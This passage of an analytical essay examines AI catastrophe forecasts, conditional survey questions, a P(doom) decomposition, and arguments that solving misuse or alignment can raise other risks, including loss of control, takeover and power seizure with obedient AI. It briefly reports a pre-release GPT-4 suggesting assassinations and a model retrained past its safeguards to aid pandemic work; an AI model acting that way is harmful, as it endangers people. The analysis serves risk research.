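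That possibility affects yieldthought's argument about misuse. In the invented example from the second section, AI capable of catastrophic misuse carried a 2 percent risk each month until AGI arrived, and AGI carried 15 percent. If a well-aligned AGI would end misuse, delaying AGI during that interval reduces total risk only if each month of delay lowers the risk from AGI by more than about 1.7 points. Ordinary safety research would not come close to that rate, although the burst of progress that Bostrom expects might for a while. Someone who believes that misuse is this dangerous has a reason to want the interval to be short, or to want developers to stop before they reach it. A pause during the interval would help only if it also kept people from misusing existing systems.

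## Forecasting surveys whose questions carry conditions

The answer in Open Philanthropy's example in the last section reversed once the survey figure became conditional. Other survey figures can be misread in the same way, because the condition is often in the instructions to respondents, which newspapers leave out.

### Timelines that assume no disruption

Katja Grace leads the largest surveys of AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts, whose *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) analyses the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that machines without human help could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

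AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, respondents put the 50 percent date at 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 round.

Because of the instruction, the timelines leave out futures in which a catastrophe stops AI research, so the 50 percent by 2042 is closer to g than to s × g. A reader who sees a 10 percent chance of such a catastrophe before 2042 should lower the 50 percent to 45 percent. Beckstead called his timeline unconditional, so his figures need no such adjustment. The instruction's condition doesn't match s exactly, since a war that only set science back ten years would also count as a major disruption. Respondents also had to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so the date doesn't depend on whether anyone would choose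 to use such machines.

Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation. This sounds nearly the same as high-level machine intelligence, but the question left out the instruction. In the 2023 survey, the 50 percent date was 2116 for every occupation and 2047 for high-level machine intelligence. In the newest round, the dates were 2098 and 2042. Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large, but they mention the instruction as one possible cause.

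Fear of disruption can't be the main reason respondents expect full automation later than high-level machine intelligence. In 2023 they gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 percent chance by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047, so perhaps 30 percent by 2037. They gave full automation only 10 percent by 2037. If fear of disruption alone explained that difference, they would have to expect a two-in-three chance of a disaster that stopped AI research within 14 years. More likely, people answer differently when they think about jobs. Respondents to the full automation question had first estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons and other occupations.

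### A narrower event with a higher median

In the surveys, all respondents also estimated the chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad", assuming that it will exist at some point. Each person in a large subset then received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table gives the 2023 answers.

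| Event | Condition or deadline | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect | High-level machine intelligence exists at some point | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | None | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | None | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances | Within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the outcome in the third row can't be more likely than the one in the second, yet its median estimate is twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent contradicted themselves. The medians also exaggerate the difference. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 when the share answering 10 or more passes half. That share was 47 percent for the broad question and 51 percent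 for the narrow one. With groups of 1,321 and 661 people, a gap of that size would arise about one time in ten even if the wording had no effect.

The wording may still have had some effect. A question that names a mechanism gives respondents a specific scenario to picture, and people often find such scenarios more believable than the general category they belong to.

In principle, subtracting the narrow answer from the broad one gives the risk from AI that people still control, which includes misuse. Here the result is minus 5 percent, so these medians can't settle the dispute between yieldthought and Beckstead. A separate question about which scenarios deserve concern over the next thirty years seems to favour yieldthought. Portfolio reports that in the newest round, about 70 percent of researchers thought AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses warranted substantial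 or extreme concern, compared with fewer than half for powerful AI with badly set goals. But Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario can cause concern because it is likely or because it would be disastrous, and their question doesn't separate the two. A virus that killed a million people would justify extreme concern, but humanity would still face the alignment problem afterward.

The first two rows are also inconsistent with each other. If AI could cause extinction only after high-level machine intelligence existed, the conditional risk should be at least as high as the unconditional one. The medians were equal, but the mean was 9 percent for the conditional question and 16.2 percent for the unconditional one. Dividing the unconditional mean by the conditional mean should give the probability of high-level machine intelligence, but the result is 180 percent.

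The format probably explains much of this. For the conditional question, respondents divided 100 percent among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, which encourages people to give something to each. For the other question, they gave a single number. Weaker AI might also cause extinction, in which case the two figures wouldn't have to be related in this way. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey*, a LessWrong post about the 2023 results, suggested a third explanation, that some respondents may think severe disempowerment would be good. The commenter also noticed that only one of the extinction questions had a time limit, of 100 years, but thought it far-fetched that much of the risk was more than a century away.

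### What changed in the newest round

In the newest round, the median answer to the broad question doubled from 5 to 10 percent, while the mean rose much less, from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. Across all three wordings, 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, compared with about 46.5 percent in 2023. Researchers had become somewhat more worried, and a small change was enough to move the median to the next round number.

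AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading venues in 2023, but only about 10 percent replied. After removing people invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The answers were 21 months old when they appeared, so they predate the incidents of 2025 and 2026.

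None of the three extinction questions specifies what people will do about the risk, so respondents had to forecast that themselves. Researchers who surveyed the audience at a Harvard event added the word "unimpeded" to the broad question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 percent before the event, about three times the 16.2 percent from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Respondents who took the word literally were estimating the risk if nobody slows AI down, a condition much like Ord's business as usual. Ord's condition doubled his total, but doubling 16.2 percent would give only about 32 percent. The researchers list other possible reasons for the higher mean, including an audience that chose to attend, answers given as ranges and more than two years of AI progress. They could have measured the added word's effect by asking a random half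 of the audience the question without it.

### An AGI date that assumes AGI arrives

The Forecasting Research Institute, which compares the forecasts of specialists and superforecasters, ran a tournament on existential risk from June to October 2022. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the participants. The medians for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, as Grace and colleagues report them, were:

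- 0.38 percent for superforecasters
- 2 percent for experts on nuclear and biological risks
- 3 percent for AI experts
- 4.75 percent for general experts on existential risk

For extinction from any cause, the median was 1 percent for superforecasters and 6 percent for the experts as a whole. These figures are unconditional and apply up to a set date, so the only adjustment left is to condition on humanity surviving until AI arrives, which hardly changes them. If other causes add 3 percentage points of risk, all of it before AI could cause extinction, the AI experts' estimate rises from 3 percent to 3.1 percent. The forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT.

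The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel several times a year. In spring 2026, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI will exist before 2100. AGI counts as existing if most panelists agree that it does, and the definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert's date was 2050.

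The headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" would omit that assumption. The experts' unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40 percent (half of 80 percent). The unconditional median is the year by which that chance reaches 50 percent, when AGI has arrived in 62.5 percent (50 ÷ 80) of the futures that include it. That year is around 2062 if the arrivals after 2050 are spread evenly over the rest of the century, and earlier if more of them come soon after 2050.

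Someone who accepts Beckstead's 15 percent and these dates would therefore put the risk from AGI built by 2050 at 6 percent, and from AGI built by 2100 at 12 percent. Treating 2050 as an unconditional median would raise the first figure to 7.5 percent.

The 40 percent is only approximate, because multiplying medians doesn't generally give the median of the products. The superforecasters' answers on Carlsmith's premises had the same problem. The institute could avoid it by multiplying each expert's two answers before taking the median.

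### Catastrophe if progress is slow or rapid

In its next survey, held in May and June 2026, the institute built conditions into the questions on purpose. It described two states of the world in 2030. If progress has been slow, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. If it has been rapid, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Panelists then estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which over 10 percent of the world's population dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for experts:

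| AI-related catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Faster progress makes the risk by 2100 five times as high. Panelists wrote that faster progress leaves society and policymakers less time to adapt, though some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

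The slow column can include risk from AGI, because its condition describes 2030 while the last forecast runs to 2100. Most of that forecast's 2 percent could come from AGI that arrives in 2045 or 2070. The difference between the columns is therefore probably smaller than the difference in risk between getting AGI and never getting it. It may also differ from the effect of speeding up AI. Rapid progress may be more common in worlds where governments regulate AI weakly, and some of the extra risk would then come from the weak regulation.

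Calculating an unconditional figure requires the probability of each scenario. If rapid progress has a one-in-four chance and progress is otherwise slow, the risk by 2100 is 4 percent. An intermediate scenario would presumably have a risk between those for slow and rapid progress, so no plausible weighting takes the total above 10 percent. Experts in the 2022 tournament gave an unconditional estimate of 12 percent for the same kind of event. The two figures come from different groups of people, so the gap doesn't show that anyone has become less worried.

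The panel's first survey can't supply the missing weight for the two columns, because it asked experts to forecast a vote. The institute had reported that experts gave rapid progress a 23 percent chance, but it corrected this after criticism. As discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* explains, the average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. If every expert were certain that exactly 23 panelists in 100 would choose it, they would give it no chance of winning a majority. If they saw a 23 percent chance that everyone would choose it and a 77 percent chance that nobody would, they would give it a 23 percent chance of winning a majority. Their average answer to the survey would be the same in both cases.

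The panel also put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent if AI progress is rapid, which leaves 5 points for causes other than AI. If progress is slow, the median expert attributed about 30 percent of the risk to AI. Because the estimated risk from AI in that case was 2 percent, this implies a total of about 6.7 percent, with 4.7 points from other causes. These figures are rough because they combine medians, but they suggest that the panel expects the risk from other causes to be about the same whether AI progress is rapid or slow.

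Those numbers offer little support for Bostrom's view that superintelligence would remove most other dangers, perhaps because the rapid scenario stops short of superintelligence. The near-equality may also hide a change, because some panelists thought AI was becoming so involved in every danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. They would count a pandemic as AI-related if its makers had used AI to design the virus, so rapid progress would move part of the pandemic risk into the AI-related category.

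### From 38 percent to 26 percent

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 entry for Open Philanthropy's contest, builds a conditional figure from questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, starting with two of them. In May 2023 forecasters gave a 38 percent chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10 percent within some five-year period before 2100. They also gave a 46 percent chance that, if a global catastrophe occurred, a failure of AI would cause it. Multiplying these gives about a 17 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100.

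The contest asked about risk given AGI by 2070, so the essay divides 17 percent by 65 percent and gets 26 percent. The 65 percent is a probability of AGI by 2070 taken from a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. This is the conversion from the first section, but the dates don't match. The 17 percent covers catastrophes up to 2100, including any caused by AGI that arrives after 2070, while the 65 percent covers only AGI that arrives by 2070.

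Suppose that out of 100 futures, 65 reach AGI by 2070, another 15 reach it between 2070 and 2100, and 17 suffer a catastrophe caused by AGI before 2100. If AGI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, the catastrophes are spread evenly over the 80 futures with AGI, a rate of 21 percent. About 14 fall among the 65 early futures and 3 among the 15 later ones. Dividing all 17 by 65 gives 26 percent, which overstates the risk from early AGI because it includes the 3 catastrophes caused by later AGI. Later AGI has less time to cause a catastrophe before 2100, so the 3 is probably too high, and the risk from AGI that arrives by 2070 lies somewhere between 21 and 26 percent.

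Two other features of the calculation also tend to make its result too high. Weaker AI could cause a catastrophe in a future that never reaches AGI, and the division attributes that risk to AGI. The essay gives Cotra's probability as over 65 percent, and a larger divisor would give a smaller result. But the result could be too low because AGI built in 2069 could cause a catastrophe in 2110, which the contest's question would include and the Metaculus question leaves out.

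The essay then divides the 26 percent by cause and by whether humanity could recover. To do this, it sorts futures by how intensely developers compete, how quickly AI improves, whether one system or several lead, and whether the AI is aligned, with a guessed probability at each step.

| Given AGI by 2070 | Loss of control | Other AI-related causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity can't recover | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
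| Humanity can recover | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

The other causes include wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes more likely while people still control it. They account for nearly two thirds of the catastrophes but only about half of the existential ones, because in the essay's estimates humanity recovers more often when people keep control of AI. This supports both yieldthought's claim that misuse deserves more attention and tailcalled's reply that most misuse would not cause an existential catastrophe. But the proportions are guesses, and the essay's only outside evidence is the 26 percent. Replacing it with 21 percent would lower the two existential figures to about 4.7 and 4.9 percent without changing their ratio.

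The essay checks its 11.7 percent against another figure from Metaculus. Forecasters gave a 68 percent chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95 percent of people, and multiplying this by 17 percent gives 12 percent. The essay treats the two figures as similar, but the 12 percent is unconditional and the 11.7 percent assumes AGI by 2070. Dividing the 12 percent by 65 percent, as the essay did with the 17 percent, gives about 18 percent, so the essay's estimate is about a third lower than Metaculus's on the same basis. The essay makes the same mistake with Carlsmith, comparing his unconditional estimate of over 10 percent with a conditional one of its own.

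*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the mean Metaculus estimate for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5 percent, with about 3 points from AI. If near-extinction is defined roughly as it was in the 2023 question, the estimated risk from AI has fallen from 12 percent to about 3 percent. Dividing by the chance of AGI to get the conditional risk would now change the figure little. The median Metaculus date for AI that can do all economically valuable work was 2032, so forecasters presumably think such AI is very likely before 2100. If they gave it a 90 percent chance, the conditional risk would be about 3.3 percent.

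A different condition, that humanity survives, may matter more. Forecasters on Metaculus compete for points, which they can collect only if humanity survives, so a forecaster who cares only about points should answer as if survival were certain. Growiec and Prettner quote a warning that this incentive probably biases the forecasts towards optimism.

### Four parts of P(doom)

Growiec and Prettner, who are economists, divide P(doom) into four probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it:

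- p₁: transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within the period
- p₂: it then takes over the most important decisions, and people can no longer intervene
- p₃: its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start
- p₄: its goals are good at first, but it can't correct them when circumstances change

There are two routes to doom, through bad goals at the start or good goals that go wrong later:

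P(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

Dividing the total risk by p₁ gives the risk once transformative AI exists, and dividing the result by p₂ gives the risk once that AI has taken over. Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates of the four parts, so they invented values that reproduce well-known totals. The last two columns below follow from those values.

| Scenario | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | P(doom) | If transformative AI arrives | If it takes over |
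|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned ASI Possible | 70% | 90% | 40% | 60% | 48% | 68% | 76% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 65% |
| Radically Agnostic | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 38% | 75% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 15% | 19% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 19% |

The second and third scenarios have almost the same total, but the arrival of transformative AI would double the agnostic's figure and leave the other unchanged. The last two scenarios have the same estimate of how dangerous an AI takeover would be, and their totals differ by a factor of forty only because their estimates of how likely a takeover is differ.

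Growiec and Prettner chose the values in the bottom row to match the superforecasters' 0.38 percent from the 2022 tournament. Real superforecasters may divide that total quite differently. Those who reviewed Carlsmith's premises put the chance of AGI by 2070 alone at 40 percent, twice the 20 percent in the bottom row, and were optimistic mainly about what would happen afterwards.

The formula also contains a filter, because goals can go wrong later only if they were good at the start. For the agnostic, bad goals at the start contribute 12.5 percentage points to the total and later failure 6.25. If researchers could guarantee good goals at the start, the total would fall by only 6.25 points, from 18.75 to 12.5 percent, because half of the futures saved from the first failure would suffer the second. A solution that also made AI easier to correct would save more of those futures, which would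 be de-risking in the sense used here.

Growiec and Prettner leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, so they say the full risk from transformative AI is higher than their estimate. They also describe every future without transformative AI as "more of the same", a benign outcome with modest economic growth. This is reasonable if p₁ assumes that nothing else goes badly wrong. If p₁ is unconditional, some of those futures lack transformative AI because a war or an engineered pandemic came first. For the agnostic, transformative AI fails to arrive in 50 of every 100 futures. If an earlier catastrophe is the reason in 10 of those, the overall risk is about 29 percent, although P(doom) is still 19 percent.

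## Arguments that solving one AI problem can raise the risk from another

Solving one AI problem may reduce the total risk less than expected, because some of the catastrophes it prevents would only give way to later ones with other causes. Some philosophers and scientists argue that it can also raise the risk from another problem. Solving misuse raises s, the chance of surviving the earlier danger, but may also raise m, the chance of a misalignment catastrophe once AGI exists. Solving alignment lowers m but may also lower s.

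### An accident that never happens

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne illustrate the problem with their "Crucial Scenario". In 2030 an AI system is capable of destroying a small city, but a safeguard stops it. Because the city survives, nobody halts AI development. AI companies then build a stronger system that can get past the safeguard, and in 2040 it destroys humanity. Without the safeguard, the loss of the city might have led to a ban on AI development.

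Their moderate optimist gives each of four ways of surviving a 50 percent chance, which puts the chance of doom at 6.25 percent. If losing the city raised the chance of a lasting ban from 50 to 60 percent, the chance of doom would fall to 5 percent. If doom kills everyone, that drop would prevent about 100 million expected deaths, far more than the population of a small city. For a city of 100,000 people, the expected deaths prevented would equal the deaths in the accident if it made a ban just one hundredth of a percentage point more likely.

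Nobody can precisely forecast the political response to a disaster, or even be sure of its direction. The loss of a city might lead to a ban on AI research, or it might persuade a government to take over the research and continue it in secret.

Cappelen and his co-authors accept that the downside of preventing an accident is hard to estimate and that many accidents would hardly affect the chance of a ban. In their replies to critics, they add that they don't support causing accidents. They recommend "accident leveraging", which means preparing to use any accidents that do happen to bring about a ban, for example by holding the whole industry responsible instead of one careless company. They also see a reason to prefer laws that make companies pay for damage afterwards over licences that keep dangerous products off the market, because licences prevent more accidents. A government that took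 this advice would accept some extra accidents for a benefit that nobody has measured.

Most AI accidents probably wouldn't lead to a ban. Small accidents are likely but unlikely to change policy, and those large enough to change it are rarer. People would also have to agree that AI caused the accident and that no minor correction would have prevented it, and they will always be tempted to blame human error. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but air pollution kills roughly 7 million people a year and cars kill over a million, and neither has led to a general ban. In *Automation and its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) find substantial ethical and practical problems with relying on accidents, which they warn "might not come in time".

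Requiring companies to report near-accidents publicly could partly remedy the problem in the Crucial Scenario. When a safeguard stops a system from destroying a city, it reveals a near-accident, and Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think near-accidents might be enough to bring about a ban. In their story, the safeguard does harm only because the near-accident changes nothing. Public reports might warn people without a city being destroyed.

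### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, make a more general argument that doesn't require a ban. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will improve her grip but can't get her to the top. If she doesn't get it, she will soon fall and break a few bones, but if she does, she will fall from higher up and may die, so giving her the chalk would be wrong.

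Their version for AI has four premises:

- AI will suffer a safety failure, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
- Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
- People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't provide AI safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't grow more dangerous over time.

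Whether a safety measure reduces the expected damage from AI can depend on whether failure is certain to happen eventually, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the damage AI could do grows by one unit a year, and each year there is a 10 percent chance of the first failure. If the danger never ends, the first failure on average comes after ten years and does 10 units of damage. A safety measure that halves the yearly chance doubles both numbers. Now suppose the danger lasts only ten years, perhaps because researchers then solve the problem for good. The measure lowers the chance of any failure from 65 to 40 percent, and the expected damage from a first failure falls from 3.0 to 2.0 units. With these numbers, the measure reduces the expected damage if the dangerous period is shorter than about 25 years and increases it if the period is longer.

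Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne expect the danger to last, largely for the same reasons that make oversight hard to sustain. They add that safety requires precision, whereas almost any uncontrolled use of great power does damage. They also describe protections and threats as both growing stronger over time. The protections may usually be ahead, but the later the threats first overtake them, the greater the disaster. These reasons are much stronger over thousands of years than over decades.

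Another weakness is that the argument ranks actions by the size of the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should save it, even though the first attack will then be much larger. They reply that later AI disasters aren't certain in the same way, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. That seems right, but it means an early failure is useful only if people learn from it. Elsewhere they doubt that people can learn from failures quickly enough to keep pace with AI. If people learn little, an early failure adds deaths without preventing later ones, and there is less reason to regret preventing it.

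The argument also changes if extinction is the worst possible outcome. Once a climber is so high that any fall would be fatal, chalk doesn't make the fall worse, and it gives the climber more time. Cappelen and his co-authors acknowledge this limit in a footnote, but add that AI might do something worse than kill everyone.

Two readers disagreed about the paper in comments on the LessWrong post *AI safety a climb to armageddon*. One, who works on alignment methods, called its argument an excellent point and admitted that the methods were vulnerable to it. The other objected that the main safety measure campaigners want is a pause, which is more like persuading the climber to stop at four feet than handing her chalk.

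### Alignment and the spread of dangerous abilities

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would confer, whether people or the ASI itself uses it. ASI might discover a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and able to kill most of humanity. If such a recipe exists, a world full of obedient systems is still in danger because some users would want to carry it out.

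Nielsen thinks work on alignment brings that world closer. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. The technique made chatbots more polite and was crucial to the launch of ChatGPT, which helped start a race towards ASI. Later techniques may similarly help developers launch stronger systems by making them acceptable to customers and governments. Armed forces and criminals can then adapt the techniques or remove the safeguards. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars was enough to retrain an openly available model to give far more help with pandemic agents.

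He still thinks alignment is necessary, but he compares it to arm strength in a swimmer, who needs strong arms but will swim worse if she trains nothing else. Companies already pay for alignment because it makes their products better, while stopping the spread of dangerous technology earns them little. He therefore advises people who want to reduce the risk to work on governance, on defences outside the AI companies or on slowing development. Such defences can be expensive. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on protection against fire, much of it built into ordinary buildings, and better matches could not have replaced that spending. Fire losses that year still came to $55 billion.

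The safety researcher Steve Byrnes objected that if a single ASI will dominate the world, what happens to everyone will depend on its goals, so alignment is the right aim. Nielsen replied that alignment work has probably brought a dominant ASI closer while making one less likely to arise at all, and admitted that the issue is very complicated. He believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, but he hopes he is wrong and gives no probability.

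His argument depends on how much governments would have improved their defences in the time lost, as well as on faster AI progress. If alignment work brings ASI forward by five years, governments lose time in which they might have prepared well enough to prevent a catastrophe. The loss would matter little if they would have neglected their defences anyway.

### Obedience to the wrong people

Solving alignment could make misuse more dangerous. A misaligned system might ignore a terrorist's orders or carry them out badly, whereas a perfectly aligned one would do what the terrorist wanted. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the bad principal problem, where the principal is whoever the system is aligned with.

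The effect of alignment on misuse depends on whom the system obeys. OpenAI trained GPT-4 first to be helpful and then to avoid harm. A tester who used a version from between the two stages reported that it did its best to satisfy any request, however deranged. When he posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field. That version, which OpenAI never intended to release, was well aligned with its user. Aligning the model more closely with OpenAI's intentions made it harder for everyone else to misuse. That alignment would give no protection if the people running the company, or a government that had taken control of it, wanted to do harm.

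Guest and colleagues also describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but still too dangerous for society. Suppose a system is worth $10 billion to its developer and $20 billion to society as a whole. An accident would cost society $1 trillion, but the developer could pay only $100 billion before going bankrupt. Release is profitable once the chance of an accident falls below 10 percent, but good for society only below 2 percent. If alignment research lowers the chance from 20 to 5 percent, the developer would release a system it would otherwise have held back, with an expected cost to society of $50 billion and a benefit of $20 billion.

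A regulator with the power to block the release could prevent this loss. Guest and colleagues recommend such licensing, along with limits on malicious groups' access to computing power and on the open release of the most powerful models. They are confident that, with measures like these, alignment work can do much more good than harm. They also doubt that incidental discoveries by alignment researchers speed up AI progress much, because so many other people are trying to make AI more capable.

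### What could go wrong after alignment

People might gradually lose their influence over the future even if every AI system did what its developer intended. Successful alignment could speed this up, since people hand over decisions more readily to systems they trust. In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that each year of development builds AI more deeply into society and so makes further development more likely, although no single year looks alarming. They accept that relatively weak AI could cause extinction this way over hundreds of years. Nielsen similarly compares AI to Facebook and X, which would be hard to turn off even if they did more harm than good, because powerful interests depend on them.

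A small group might also use obedient AI to seize power. A coup usually needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse, and machines that always obeyed would remove that obstacle. Nielsen suggests studying why the United States has never had a military coup, even though its armed forces are so powerful. He also sees a dilemma in which either one organisation uses its aligned ASI to dominate everyone else, or several organisations build their own and come into conflict.

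Spreading ASI among many developers would make a seizure of power harder, but its effect on misalignment could go either way. In a simple model that Cappelen and his co-authors discuss, each superintelligent system has a 60 percent chance of being aligned. If there is only one system, humanity has a 60 percent chance of surviving and a 40 percent chance of losing everything. If there are many and they bargain peacefully, the aligned ones end up with about 60 percent of the world's resources and humanity survives. Most people would prefer the second outcome. But the systems might fight, the misaligned ones might be stronger, or a few of them might find it easy to destroy humanity whatever the others did.

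Neither Nielsen nor Cappelen and his co-authors give a probability for a gradual loss of influence or a seizure of power. The formula can include one. Let r be the chance that one of these outcomes ruins humanity's future if AGI arrives and causes no misalignment catastrophe:

overall risk = (1 − s) + s × g × (m + (1 − m) × r)

With s at 0.9, g at 0.8, m at 10 percent and r at 5 percent, overall risk is 20.4 percent. Solving alignment completely, which reduces m to zero, lowers it to 13.6 percent. But if obedient systems also made it easier to seize power and raised r to 14.5 percent, solving alignment would leave overall risk unchanged at 20.4 percent.

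### Solutions that help with the next problem

There is also a good case that solving one problem helps solve another, as yieldthought claimed for misuse and alignment. According to Guest and colleagues, a system that reliably follows its developer's intentions is less likely to pursue goals nobody wants and more likely to refuse a criminal's request. Tools that detect unusual behaviour could reveal either misuse or misalignment. Good security for a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, keeps the model away from both terrorists and reckless companies that would release it too soon.

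Experience with one generation of AI may also help with the next. Researchers working on scalable oversight want to use each aligned system to test a more capable one. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider this an open empirical problem, but suggest estimating the approach's chance of success from its track record.

Institutions built to address one AI problem can also help with another. For example, inspectors appointed to prevent misuse could later catch misaligned systems. Nielsen imagines telling people in 5000 BC that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power. They would probably have expected ruin, but later generations developed the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers. He thinks it would be foolish to assume that governance will improve fast enough again.

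Even the climbing argument allows for measures that make a fall both less likely and less harmful. If someone fixed handles to the rock instead of giving the climber chalk, she would be less likely to fall, and she could grab a handle to slow herself if she did. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne concede that this could be a great idea. Strict limits on the equipment and accounts an AI system can reach are more like handles than chalk, since they reduce the damage whether the system acts on its own or on a criminal's orders.

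### Adding up the effects

One calculation can include both kinds of effect. If s is 0.9, g is 0.8 and m is 10 percent, overall risk is 10 + 0.72 × 10, or 17.2 percent, leaving out the risks that r describes. Solving misuse would raise s to 1. It might also raise g to, say, 0.95, because misuse would no longer provoke restrictions that stop AGI.

| What happens | s | g | m | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
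| Nothing changes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10% | 17.2% |
| Solving misuse leaves m alone | 1 | 0.95 | 10% | 9.5% |
| Solving misuse removes warnings | 1 | 0.95 | 18% | 17.1% |
| Solving misuse helps with alignment | 1 | 0.95 | 5% | 4.8% |
| Better alignment has no side effects | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5% | 13.6% |
| Better alignment spreads dangerous abilities | 0.87 | 0.95 | 5% | 17.1% |

If solving misuse leaves m unchanged, overall risk falls by almost half. That gain disappears if m rises to about 18 percent. This could happen if, without the solution, half of the futures with AGI would have included a misuse disaster that humanity survived and learned from. Suppose m was 2 percent in those futures and 18 percent in the others, for an average of 10 percent. Solving misuse prevents the disasters that served as warnings, so m becomes 18 percent in every future.

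This requires each warning to remove almost nine tenths of the later risk. If a warning only halved the risk, m would rise to 13.3 percent and overall risk would be 12.7 percent, still a large improvement. The gain disappears only if the share of futures with a warning, multiplied by the fraction of the risk that a warning removes, is at least 45 percent. If 60 percent of futures had a warning, for example, each warning would have to remove three quarters of the risk.

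Besides lost warnings, m could rise because solving misuse changes which futures reach AGI. Out of 100 futures, 72 originally reached AGI, and 95 reach it after people solve misuse. The 23 additional futures may be unusually careless ones that misuse would have ended or restrictions would have held back. If m stays at 10 percent in the original 72, it would have to be about 43 percent in the additional 23 to cancel the gain from solving misuse.

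A smaller side effect is enough for Nielsen's argument. Halving m lowers overall risk by 3.6 points, but if better alignment also raises g to 0.95, a fall in s from 90 to 87 percent cancels almost all of that reduction. A change in s has more effect because misuse can happen in any future, while misalignment is a risk only in futures where humanity survives and reaches AGI. If alignment work eliminated misalignment risk, overall risk would exceed its starting level only if s fell below 83 percent.

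### Evidence that would change m

Researchers could test whether solving misuse helps with alignment by training one copy of a model to refuse malicious requests and comparing it with a copy that lacks that training, in situations where nobody asks either to do harm. If the first copy also misbehaved less on its own, and the difference lasted as the models became more capable, that would be a reason to lower m. If the training changed only how the model answered dangerous requests, m should stay about the same.

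The value of warnings depends on how people respond to them. Losing the warnings would hardly raise m if governments respond to misuse only by policing people, but would raise it more if they respond by requiring safety tests and limiting what AI may do without supervision. Evidence on whether near-accidents lead to the same rules as accidents would be especially useful, because if they do, a safeguard can prevent the harm and still leave the warning.

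The relevant evidence for the dangerous valley is how developers use better safety techniques. They might make a planned release safer, or they might release a more dangerous system than they otherwise would have. Comparing a company's release plans before and after a technical advance would help show which happened, though outsiders rarely see those plans.

Forecasters could also estimate m under three conditions: developers solve misuse by training models to refuse, governments solve it by policing users, or humanity survives it by luck. Because more competent societies are more likely to solve misuse, forecasters should estimate m as if someone had brought about each condition in the world as it is now.

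## What the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 show about the order of problems

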